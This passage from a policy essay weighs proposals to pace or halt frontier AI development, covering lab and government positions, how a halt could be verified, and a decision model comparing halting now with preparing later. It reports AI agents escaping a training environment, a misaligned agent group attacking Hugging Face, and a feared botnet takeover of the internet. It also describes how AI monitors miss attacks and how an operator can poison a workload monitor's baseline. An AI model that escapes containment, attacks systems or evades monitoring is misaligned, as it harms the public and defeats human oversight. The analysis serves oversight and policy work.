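Signatories' comments suggest that the ambiguous wording covered a wide range of views. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but assured followers who want faster progress that "I will fight to ensure we don't pause forever".

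Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave the mildest interpretation of pacing. He said that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would leave AI progressing "much faster than even today's rate". Pacing in this sense would only prevent an explosion in the speed of research. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to holding off on attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off.

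Mowshowitz's position shifted during the summer. Before the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz opposed forcing labs to slow down just for its own sake, because the tools for doing so were poor and it was too early, but wanted any lab that failed stricter safety tests to stop capabilities work until it passed. Some weeks after the attack, Mowshowitz still did not think a full pause was warranted, but added that this "could quickly change". If people don't prepare, Mowshowitz expects them either to wait too long or, more likely, to slow AI down clumsily with whatever tools are available.

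Some critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would protect the biggest companies, or of advertising how powerful the companies' products were. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone O'Callahan knows who signed is sincere. O'Callahan suspects that the accusations come partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if people at the labs really believed what they signed. They evidently do, but employees can sincerely make a request that also suits their employers. Sam Altman told reporters in Washington that the petition was "very important" and that OpenAI had taken part in its "language", according to notes reprinted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

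The companies that endorsed the statement disagree on some of what a slowdown would involve. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter, published shortly before, that praised the tradition of open-source software. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on models with public weights, but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. On the same visit to Washington, Altman called open source an "important part of the ecosystem". A government that tried to pace frontier development would have to decide how to treat models with public weights, because the term "pacing" doesn't specify this.

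### What the companies propose

In July, Dario Amodei signed a request for the means to slow AI development, and by September he wanted to slow it. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack looked like a preview of worse attacks. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

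The essay sets out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately and alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
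3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also rejects the 2023 proposal for a pause, arguing that nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so in his view studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The anonymous lab employee who argued for a conditional pause in 2023 made much the same point about waiting for better models. Amodei thinks those better models now exist, but he wants a slowdown instead of a pause.

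In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He then outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (including a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build better ones), and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

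Amodei's proposal goes further than the word "pacing" suggests. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he says the government should be able to block releases, and also training and deployment inside a company, if they present an unacceptable risk to the public. Although he rejects a pause, he is asking for a legal power to stop particular training runs, which Winter and Bullock did not include in their list.

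Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei's September essay, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously. Goertzel himself was unimpressed. Lifland and Mowshowitz, who fear AI more than Goertzel does, had other objections. Lifland objects that the second essay seems to promise that a domestic slowdown alone would make the risks very small, and that it contains little about an agreement with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz criticizes what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the front of the industry so that its safety practices spread to other companies. Mowshowitz finds those practices "woefully inadequate" and points out that staying near the front also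 encourages others to race to superintelligence.

OpenAI's position changed as well. In July it endorsed the employees' statement and said that AI development might eventually accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published *People Must Remain in Control of the Future*. They want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

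OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they think every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. In principle this allows a halt of any length. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Constantin also reports them saying that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". They use this experience to argue for shared rules, so that a cautious lab doesn't fall behind.

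Both companies thus combine some restraint now with a request for common rules later. Fortune reported in September that each had taken steps to pause training while it investigated its own incidents, and that both were said to be working on new, more powerful models at the same time.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but disagrees about who can fix it. He doesn't think the companies should set the pace at all. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his interests, since Amodei was very worried about AI but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to their supervisors when the government can impose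 serious penalties.

People who otherwise want different things share this objection. Winter and Bullock also argue that companies should not decide alone how to weigh AI's benefits and dangers, and that a consortium of labs would have no legal means of dealing with a member that stopped cooperating. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wants democratic processes to determine the pace. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, does not trust national governments to set the pace either, and proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity.

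### How governments have responded

The US government has not adopted any of these words. According to Goertzel, the White House pushed back against Amodei's September essay. But officials had already shown that summer they would hold back particular models. Nolan reports that they made OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers because its capabilities were similar to those that had earlier led to restrictions on Anthropic's models.

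According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could tell others whether a company had slowed down, though they would not slow it down themselves. The administration therefore seems to have endorsed something a later halt would need, even though it pushed back against a call to slow down. Amodei presumably has an interest in describing the accord as agreement with Anthropic.

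Other American politicians have been blunter. Sanders wants a pause. The sponsors of the state laws on frontier AI described the summer's incidents as "a warning shot to us all", according to the New York State Assembly. MIRI uses almost the same phrase for the kind of event that might lead governments to halt AI, but in September the sponsors asked the labs for an immediate pacing framework rather than a halt.

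The US and China have made a small start on cooperation. Around a state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded. The hotline would not commit either country to slowing down, but it would be useful whichever course they choose. They could use it to warn each other of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and officials who have already spoken about incidents might find it easier to negotiate limits.

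Chinese observers have noticed how much the American proposals depend on China. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, which does not speak for the Chinese government, concludes that Anthropic's June 2026 call for a pause mechanism was an offer to join a conditional and collective pause. Leading labs in several countries would stop together and verify that the others had stopped, and both the US and China would have to join. The analysis also treats the proposal as part of Anthropic's long-term effort to build a public narrative about safety. That suspicion makes a conditional pause harder to achieve, because Chinese officials who regard the offer as marketing have little reason to respond, and the condition for pausing cannot be met without China.

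## What a capacity to halt consists of

To halt frontier AI development on demand, governments would have to know where the chips are and what their owners use them for. Someone would have to detect a breach, order a stop, confirm that the work had stopped, and respond to anyone who refused. Failure at one step can make the others useless. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this to taxation, where a tax code achieves little without collection, and collection without audits invites fraud.

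*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper by three MIRI researchers, lists 35 measures that would contribute to a capacity to halt and grades them by how ready the technology is. In mid-2025, 15 faced no technological hurdle, 12 needed significant work and 8 had no working prototype. Most of the ready measures are long-established methods, such as tracking shipments, inspecting data centres, protecting whistleblowers and spying. The least ready are mostly advanced hardware and software, such as chips that enforce limits on their own use. A government could therefore begin with measures that rely mainly on staff and administration. It would still have to hire the inspectors, because "ready" here means only that the technology exists.

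### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

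Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had matched just 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

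The usual way to find a large data centre is to look for its cooling equipment. Researchers measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

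All this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that someone could hide 100,000 under the sea, but that hiding them in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies, and send inspectors to check suspicious sites. They might also visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter already has the power supply a data centre would need.

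Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress estimates, in the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, that about 10,000 random inspections a year would give 90% confidence that the world's chips are where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000. Software could also check locations. A server sends a message to a chip and times the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Nvidia has already implemented this, and the CHIP Security Act, a bill before Congress at the time of the interview, dealt with location checks on exported chips. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues had given location tracking built into chips their lowest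 grade, so at least a simple version arrived quickly. Governments still lack a shared registry to compare the results with, and the timing check cannot find a chip whose owner never connects it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A halt that let people keep using existing models would require inspectors to distinguish running a model from training a new one, and to do so without learning trade secrets. Arms control offers a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty banning some nuclear missiles, American inspectors X-rayed railway cars leaving a Soviet factory. The scans showed each missile's diameter, which was enough to identify the banned types, without revealing the secret parts of its design.

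Many AI chips already contain a secure area that can sign a record of what ran inside it. An honest operator can use this to prove that it ran a particular program. But a halt requires proof that the operator ran nothing else, which is much harder to provide.

Engineers are trying to solve this with devices outside the chip. About 40 people met in Berkeley for a workshop that the Future of Life Institute initiated, and mostly agreed on a basic design, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The operator declares what its chips are doing. Inspectors check the declaration using devices added to the existing data centre, and re-examine samples of the work in a separate, closely guarded cluster. Neither country has to trust chips made by the other.

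One such device measures electric current. In a November 2026 demonstration at a company called Amodo Design, Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Earlier researchers had trained software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. It identified training with about 97% accuracy but did much worse against some disguises missing from its examples. Kimpson instead trained a monitor only on the declared work, in this case idling and running a model, and it raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

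The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because the operator controls the chip while inspectors make the recording. The monitor sets its alarm level so that 5% of one set of recordings would exceed it. If the operator secretly trains a model during 5% of that set, the alarm level rises to match the training. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work, or 90 seconds in about half an hour of recording. In one test, where training ran alongside declared work, the monitor then missed all of the training. A simple check would have suggested that the monitor was working, because it still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work.

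This is an impressive result for one chip and one small model. A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise until the monitor no longer detects it. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to estimate a rate. Inspectors could combine the signals from many chips, but somebody would have to show that this works.

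*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a different device, a gateway that would monitor the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and compute a short fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors receive only the fingerprints. The inspectors then pick some fingerprints at random and ask for the matching data, which the operator sends to the guarded cluster for checking. If the operator has lied about a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks will expose at least one lie with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching a lie, however much data the site handles.

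The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, if guards made sure there was no other connection. It would not prevent the training run itself. Nobody had built such a gateway when the design appeared in June 2026.

### Watching the research

Controlling chips is only part of halting AI development, because researchers can improve algorithms without many of them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so people trying to advance the frontier would eventually need enough chips to attract attention.

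Scher lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying a ban, some of which come from other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI companies could host similar auditors. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does, and offer asylum to their families. AI tools could read a company's code and report only suspected breaches. Scher guesses informally that a ban with criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its former level.

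The spread of automated research makes this harder to predict. Copies of an AI that does research are easier to hide than people, especially if the model is small. But few people would object to a government reading everything such an AI wrote, while many would object to it reading everything a person wrote.

### Who can order a stop

A company can stop its own work, but even this takes some preparation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a large AI system runs on many machines, so no single switch turns it off. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by an agent. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI thinks the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face.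 Such monitors still miss a lot. When Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, half of the attacks escaped detection every time.

It is less clear who could order a company to stop. The export controls that American officials used in the summer of 2026 applied only to finished models. Fist thinks officials could also use existing powers over chip exports to require features such as location checks, but that would not let them stop a training run inside the United States. Amodei proposed in November that officials have the power to block training, but Congress has not clearly given it to them.

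Companies that agreed among themselves to stop might violate competition law. In the US, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like one. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to challenge an arrangement, but that doesn't stop a customer or a smaller rival from suing. Congress could protect companies better by passing a statute that allows specific safety agreements, and could do so long before anyone needed to use it.

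An international halt would also require foreign inspectors to have a legal right to enter private data centres, and the US Senate would have to approve any formal treaty by a two-thirds vote. The right to inspect may still go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but according to Scher, no state has ever demanded one.

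### Confirming the stop and enforcing it

Confirming that a known data centre has stopped is fairly easy if the order is to switch everything off. The operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, and inspectors can check that it stays off. Chip factories are also easy to check, because a rival can watch them by satellite and monitor their electricity use. Barnett and colleagues therefore describe a halt that stops only the production of new AI chips. It would leave existing chips running, but countries could verify it without inspecting data centres.

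Much less has been written on how to respond to a country that cheats. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not cover who would run the system or settle disputes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a pause between two countries, in which the penalty for cheating is that the other country resumes development. That threat deters cheating only if the honest country finds out early enough to recover its position. Fast monitoring at data centres would be of little use if governments then spent six months arguing about what the monitors had recorded.

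### People and rehearsals

Few people work on any of this. Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that "definitely less than 50" engineers work on verification, and that he had probably dealt with nearly all of them. *Time* magazine's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes "a small group of engineers". Many thousands of people already design data-centre networks or test whether chips resist tampering, so more funding could enlarge the field quickly. This would be easier in the US than in China, where almost nobody works on verifying AI treaties, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. China would have little reason to trust equipment that only its rival had designed and tested.

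The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, has about 30 staff and a budget of about $15 million. An inspectorate that made three times as many visits as the IAEA would need far more of both. It would also need the right to inspect undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors in Iraq visited only the sites that the government had declared, and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later received stronger powers. Governments could write such powers into an AI agreement from the start.

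Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who took part in the same interview, wants experts from other countries involved as well, because China could easily dismiss an accusation that came only from the US, and the US could do the same with one from China. The closest precedent may be the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). START had detailed rules for checking compliance, but it governed weapons owned by two governments, whereas private companies own most AI chips.

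Rehearsals for a halt have barely begun. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo runs exercises in which officials act out an AI crisis over two or three hours, and an interviewer suggested holding one for world leaders at the United Nations. This would be good practice for deciding whether to halt AI development, but it would not show whether the official with the authority to stop a data centre can reach the person who can switch it off.

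### How long the missing parts would take

The experts' estimates range from months to years. They are rough, and they mostly leave out the time that governments would need to negotiate.

| Component | Estimated time | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration model of the gateway for data-centre cables | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Rough system using today's chips and many human inspectors | About 12 months | Fist |
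| Monitoring devices that can resist tampering by a major state | Well over a year | Egan |
| Redesigned chips that make up most of the world's compute | At least two years, if the design is ready now | Fist |

Money would not shorten all of these equally. More engineers could build and attack prototypes faster, but a chipmaker must settle a design about a year before production, and the new chips then take at least another year to outnumber the old ones. Fist says many people at frontier labs expect recursive self-improvement within 18 months. If they are right, redesigned chips would arrive too late, and governments would have to rely on the rough system. Fist calls that system "extremely brittle" because someone willing to tamper with the chips could defeat it.

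### Why the capacity decays

If governments built all of this and then left it unchanged, better algorithms would make it less effective each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, and a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would stop covering it after about 15 months.

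In the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the limit above which training is forbidden ranges from 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty to 10²⁷ in two others. At a sixfold gain each year, that thousandfold difference amounts to less than four years of progress.

Physical detection becomes harder in the same way. A project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 2,800 in two years, well below the size at which satellite images reliably reveal a site. The number of places to search would grow too. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to one estimate, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

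Regulators can respond by lowering the limit. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change its compute threshold without a full new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators lower a limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. This keeps the rule up to date, but each reduction covers more chip owners and requires more inspections, and eventually the limit applies to amounts of compute too small for inspectors to find. The only other remedy is to slow algorithmic progress. A halt would probably do this to some extent, since researchers could no longer test their ideas at the largest scale. Sixfold may therefore be too pessimistic for the years after a halt begins, though it is a reasonable figure for the years spent preparing one.

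Gan describes a second cause of decay, which would begin during the halt. In the model, one country is six months ahead and both agree to pause. If the lagging country cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress had come from copying the leader and it would have less to copy as the gap closed. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so by month 24 it could catch up in only 5.74 months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, which requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

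Gan took many of the inputs from a fictional scenario, so the exact months mean little. The direction of the results and the effect of cheaper inspections are more convincing. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it means that the countries never reach one. Cheaper verification would therefore make a halt last longer. A ban on new AI chips would also help, by stopping the growth in compute that brings the agreement closer to its end.

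### Allowing safety research during a halt

A halt that stops everything is the simplest to design. Carlsmith points out that the design becomes much harder if governments want safety research to continue and want a way to approve further development. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off. But safety researchers need to run powerful models and sometimes train them, and Kimpson's monitor could not distinguish training that makes a model safer from training that makes it more capable. Often the same experiment would do both, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

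Inspectors would therefore have to understand the research as well as monitor electricity use. Several of Scher's measures would help. Researchers could register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication, while resident auditors checked that the work matched the plan. Testers could look for unexplained jumps in a model's abilities, which might mean a supposed safety project had been doing something else. Someone would still have to decide which plans to allow, and a strict reviewer might block the research that the halt was meant to make time for.

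An international body deciding whether to approve a more capable model could hardly judge its safety without learning how it worked, so American and Chinese developers might have to share algorithms with each other. Carlsmith expects governments to find this hard to accept, but adds that lab security might be so bad that rivals would have stolen the secrets anyway.

The approval rules would also have to allow for secret projects that evade the halt. If one is catching up, requiring a very high standard of safety could let the least careful developer take the lead. Carlsmith would let the standard change in such a case. That is sensible, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate how close their secret rivals are.

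Governments could avoid these difficulties for a while by stopping everything first and working out the rest later. Someone who thinks that current safety research is hopeless, or too likely to produce more capable models by accident, might prefer a total stop. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain one for decades, and thinks they would be less willing to join a halt that had no route to approval. In Gan's model, verified safety research by both countries during the pause makes cooperation more valuable, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. It seems best to build the capacity for a total stop first, because it needs the least technology, and to write the rules for research before any halt begins. Otherwise, arguments about the rules could take up much of the halt.

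### Days from an order to a verified stop

A government that claims it can halt AI development should be able to say how many days it would take, after the order, for outsiders to be able to confirm that the work had stopped.

OpenAI aims to stop a dangerous agent inside the company within 30 minutes, but only OpenAI would know whether it had met that target. Operators of the large data centres the US government knows about could probably cut the power within a day. The delay would come from legal disputes over the order and from finding enough qualified people to check every site. As of late 2026, a halt that included China would take at least a year plus the time to negotiate, because Fist's rough system would take about a year to set up. That would be too late if a trigger gave only a few months' warning. Nobody could ever confirm that a well-hidden cluster had stopped if they didn't know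 it existed.

Officials could measure this with a drill. They would choose a data centre at random, issue the order without notice, and time how long it took until an inspector from another country signed a statement that the chips were idle. They would have to publish both the number of days and the size of the smallest cluster the result covered. Others could then test a claim such as "Ten days, for every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents". If algorithms became six times as efficient over the following year, the same ten days would have to cover every cluster above about 1,700 H100-equivalents.

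## How to compare the two courses as options

Halting AI development now means acting on today's evidence. Those who would rather prepare to halt it later hope to have better evidence by then, but it may come too late, or they may be unable to act on it. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, when the usual question was whether to build on wild land.

### The value of waiting

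Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied irreversible decisions. A government deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir can still flood it next year if it waits, but it cannot undo the flooding. If it will soon know more about what the valley is worth, it has an extra reason to wait, even if waiting has drawbacks. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of keeping the choice open while learning more. The OECD explains that it arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together.

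Suppose a dam is worth 60, and the untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. The valley is worth 50 on average, so a government that expects to learn nothing more should build the dam. Now suppose that a survey will reveal the valley's true worth next year, and that a year's delay costs 5. If the government waits, it has an even chance of keeping a valley worth 100 or building a dam worth 60. That averages 80, or 75 after the cost of the delay, which is 15 more than building now. Without the survey, a government that waited would still build the dam and get 60 instead of an average of 80, before the cost of the delay, so the quasi-option value is 20.

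### When learning does not favour caution

This argument depends on whether people can learn by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If a government can find out how a dam affects a valley only by building a small one, it learns nothing by leaving the valley alone. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause on similar grounds, because he thought researchers needed more capable models before they could learn much about alignment.

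The prospect of learning can also be a reason to take fewer precautions now. A coastal town that doesn't know whether the sea will rise may be wise to build a sea wall today if it will never find out in time. If it will know in ten years and could still build the wall then, it can wait and avoid spending money it couldn't recover on a wall it may not need. As the OECD notes, the costs of a policy can be irreversible too.

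The 1974 result is also less reliable when people can choose how much to develop, instead of all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing in that case. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that it fails if people are very unwilling to accept a worse year now in return for a better one later. Governments can slow AI development by any amount, so Arrow and Fisher's result alone does not prove that they should.

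### Which choice is irreversible

People on both sides of the AI debate can appeal to quasi-option value. Those who want a halt now can say that nobody could undo human extinction, and that no developer can take back model weights it has published. They see a halt as the choice that keeps options open.

But a halt may also be hard to undo. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become permanent, and that governments might create a lasting system of control to enforce it. He also points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI would have led to cures in time for some of them, lifting the halt later would not help them.

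A later generation could lift a bad ban, but extinction is irreversible. That is a good reason to give extinction more weight, but the likelihood of each outcome still matters.

Preparing to halt later also differs from the valley example, where the government keeps the bulldozers out while it waits for the survey. A government that only prepares lets the bulldozers carry on and relies on being able to stop them in time, so it keeps its options open only if several things go right.

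### A model of the two courses

A simple model helps show how much has to go right. All the numbers are invented. Preparation goes fairly badly in the "weak" column and well in the "strong" column.

| Symbol | Meaning | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | Chance that unchecked development ends in catastrophe | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *L* | Loss if it does | 100 | 100 |
| *h*₀ | Chance that a halt with today's tools prevents the catastrophe | 0.3 | 0.3 |
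| *s* | Chance that people see the danger in time | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| *r* | Chance that the tools are ready | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *u* | Chance that somebody uses them | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| *h* | Chance that a halt with those tools works | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A halt now prevents an expected loss of *dLh*₀. Preparation prevents *dLsruh*, because people must see the danger, have the tools, use them and succeed. Leaving aside the cost of a later halt for the moment, halting now is better if

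*dL*(*h*₀ − *sruh*) > *C*

where *C* is the extra cost of halting now.

In the weak case, *sruh* is 0.168, so the left side is 20 × (0.3 − 0.168) = 2.64, and halting now is better if its drawbacks total less than that. A later halt would be more likely to work (80% against 30%), but it has only a 21% chance of happening. In the strong case, *sruh* rises to 0.518 and the left side falls to about −4.4, so preparation is better even if halting now has no drawbacks.

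The two courses prevent the same expected loss when *sruh* equals *h*₀. If *s*, *r* and *u* are equal, each has to be about 72%. That is demanding, given that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked another company, and that even the rough verification system Fist describes would take about a year to set up. In the weak case, neither perfect warning nor perfect tools would by itself make preparation the better course, but raising *u* to 90% would, so engineers who want preparation to succeed have strong reason to care about politics.

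Someone who puts the danger, *d*, at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% can agree about which course prevents more catastrophes, because *d* multiplies both sides equally. They will still disagree about how much to give up to prevent the extra catastrophes. If a halt now requires giving up an extra 2, it is worth it in the weak case only if *d* is above about 15%.

The model is also easy to misuse, because *s*, *r*, *u* and *h* may depend on each other. Suppose half of all dangers would be dramatic: everyone would notice them and 90% of governments would act. The other half would be quiet, and people would notice 40% of them and act on 10% of those. The averages are *s* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.5, which multiply to 35%, but the actual chance of both noticing and acting is 47%. With the other weak numbers unchanged, this reduces the advantage of halting from 2.64 to about 1.5. The right value of *u*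 is therefore the chance that people would use the tools after seeing the danger, which may be much higher than their willingness to use them today.

### Halting while building the tools

Governments could also halt now and build better tools during the halt. If the halt failed to prevent the danger, they might still prevent it later. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is *h*₀ + (1 − *h*₀)*sruh*.

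| Course | Expected loss prevented, weak | Expected loss prevented, strong |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Prepare only | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| Halt now and prepare | 8.4 | 13.3 |

Ignoring drawbacks, doing both prevents more than either course alone. A halt might also give engineers more time. If this raised *r* from 0.6 to 0.9, the combined figure in the weak case would increase from 8.4 to 9.5. But an immediate halt adds less when the preparation is better, with 5.0 added in the weak case and 2.9 in the strong one.

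An early halt might instead make a later one less likely to succeed, for instance by convincing people that halts are pointless. In the strong case, the combined course would become worse than preparation alone only if the early halt cut the chance of a successful later halt from 52% to below 31%. In the weak case, preparation alone is so unlikely to work that an early halt would prevent more loss even if it made every later attempt fail.

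The two attempts are probably not fully independent, because a country that refuses to join the first halt may also refuse to join the second. That would make the combined course less valuable than these figures indicate.

### The cost of false alarms

So far the model does not include the loss from a later halt, including one that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose any halt causes a loss of 5, and that when there is no real danger, there is a 20% chance (*f*) that people mistakenly believe there is one.

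A halt now costs 5 for certain, even though *d* is 0.2 and there is therefore an 80% chance that no catastrophe was coming. A government that prepares halts only if an alarm goes off and it can and does respond. The chance of this is *ru*[*ds* + (1 − *d*)*f*], or 9% in the weak case, which makes the expected cost 0.45. Halting now costs 4.55 more than preparing and prevents only 2.64 more in expected harm, so preparing is the better option even in the weak case. Halting now would be better only if a halt cost less than about 2.9.

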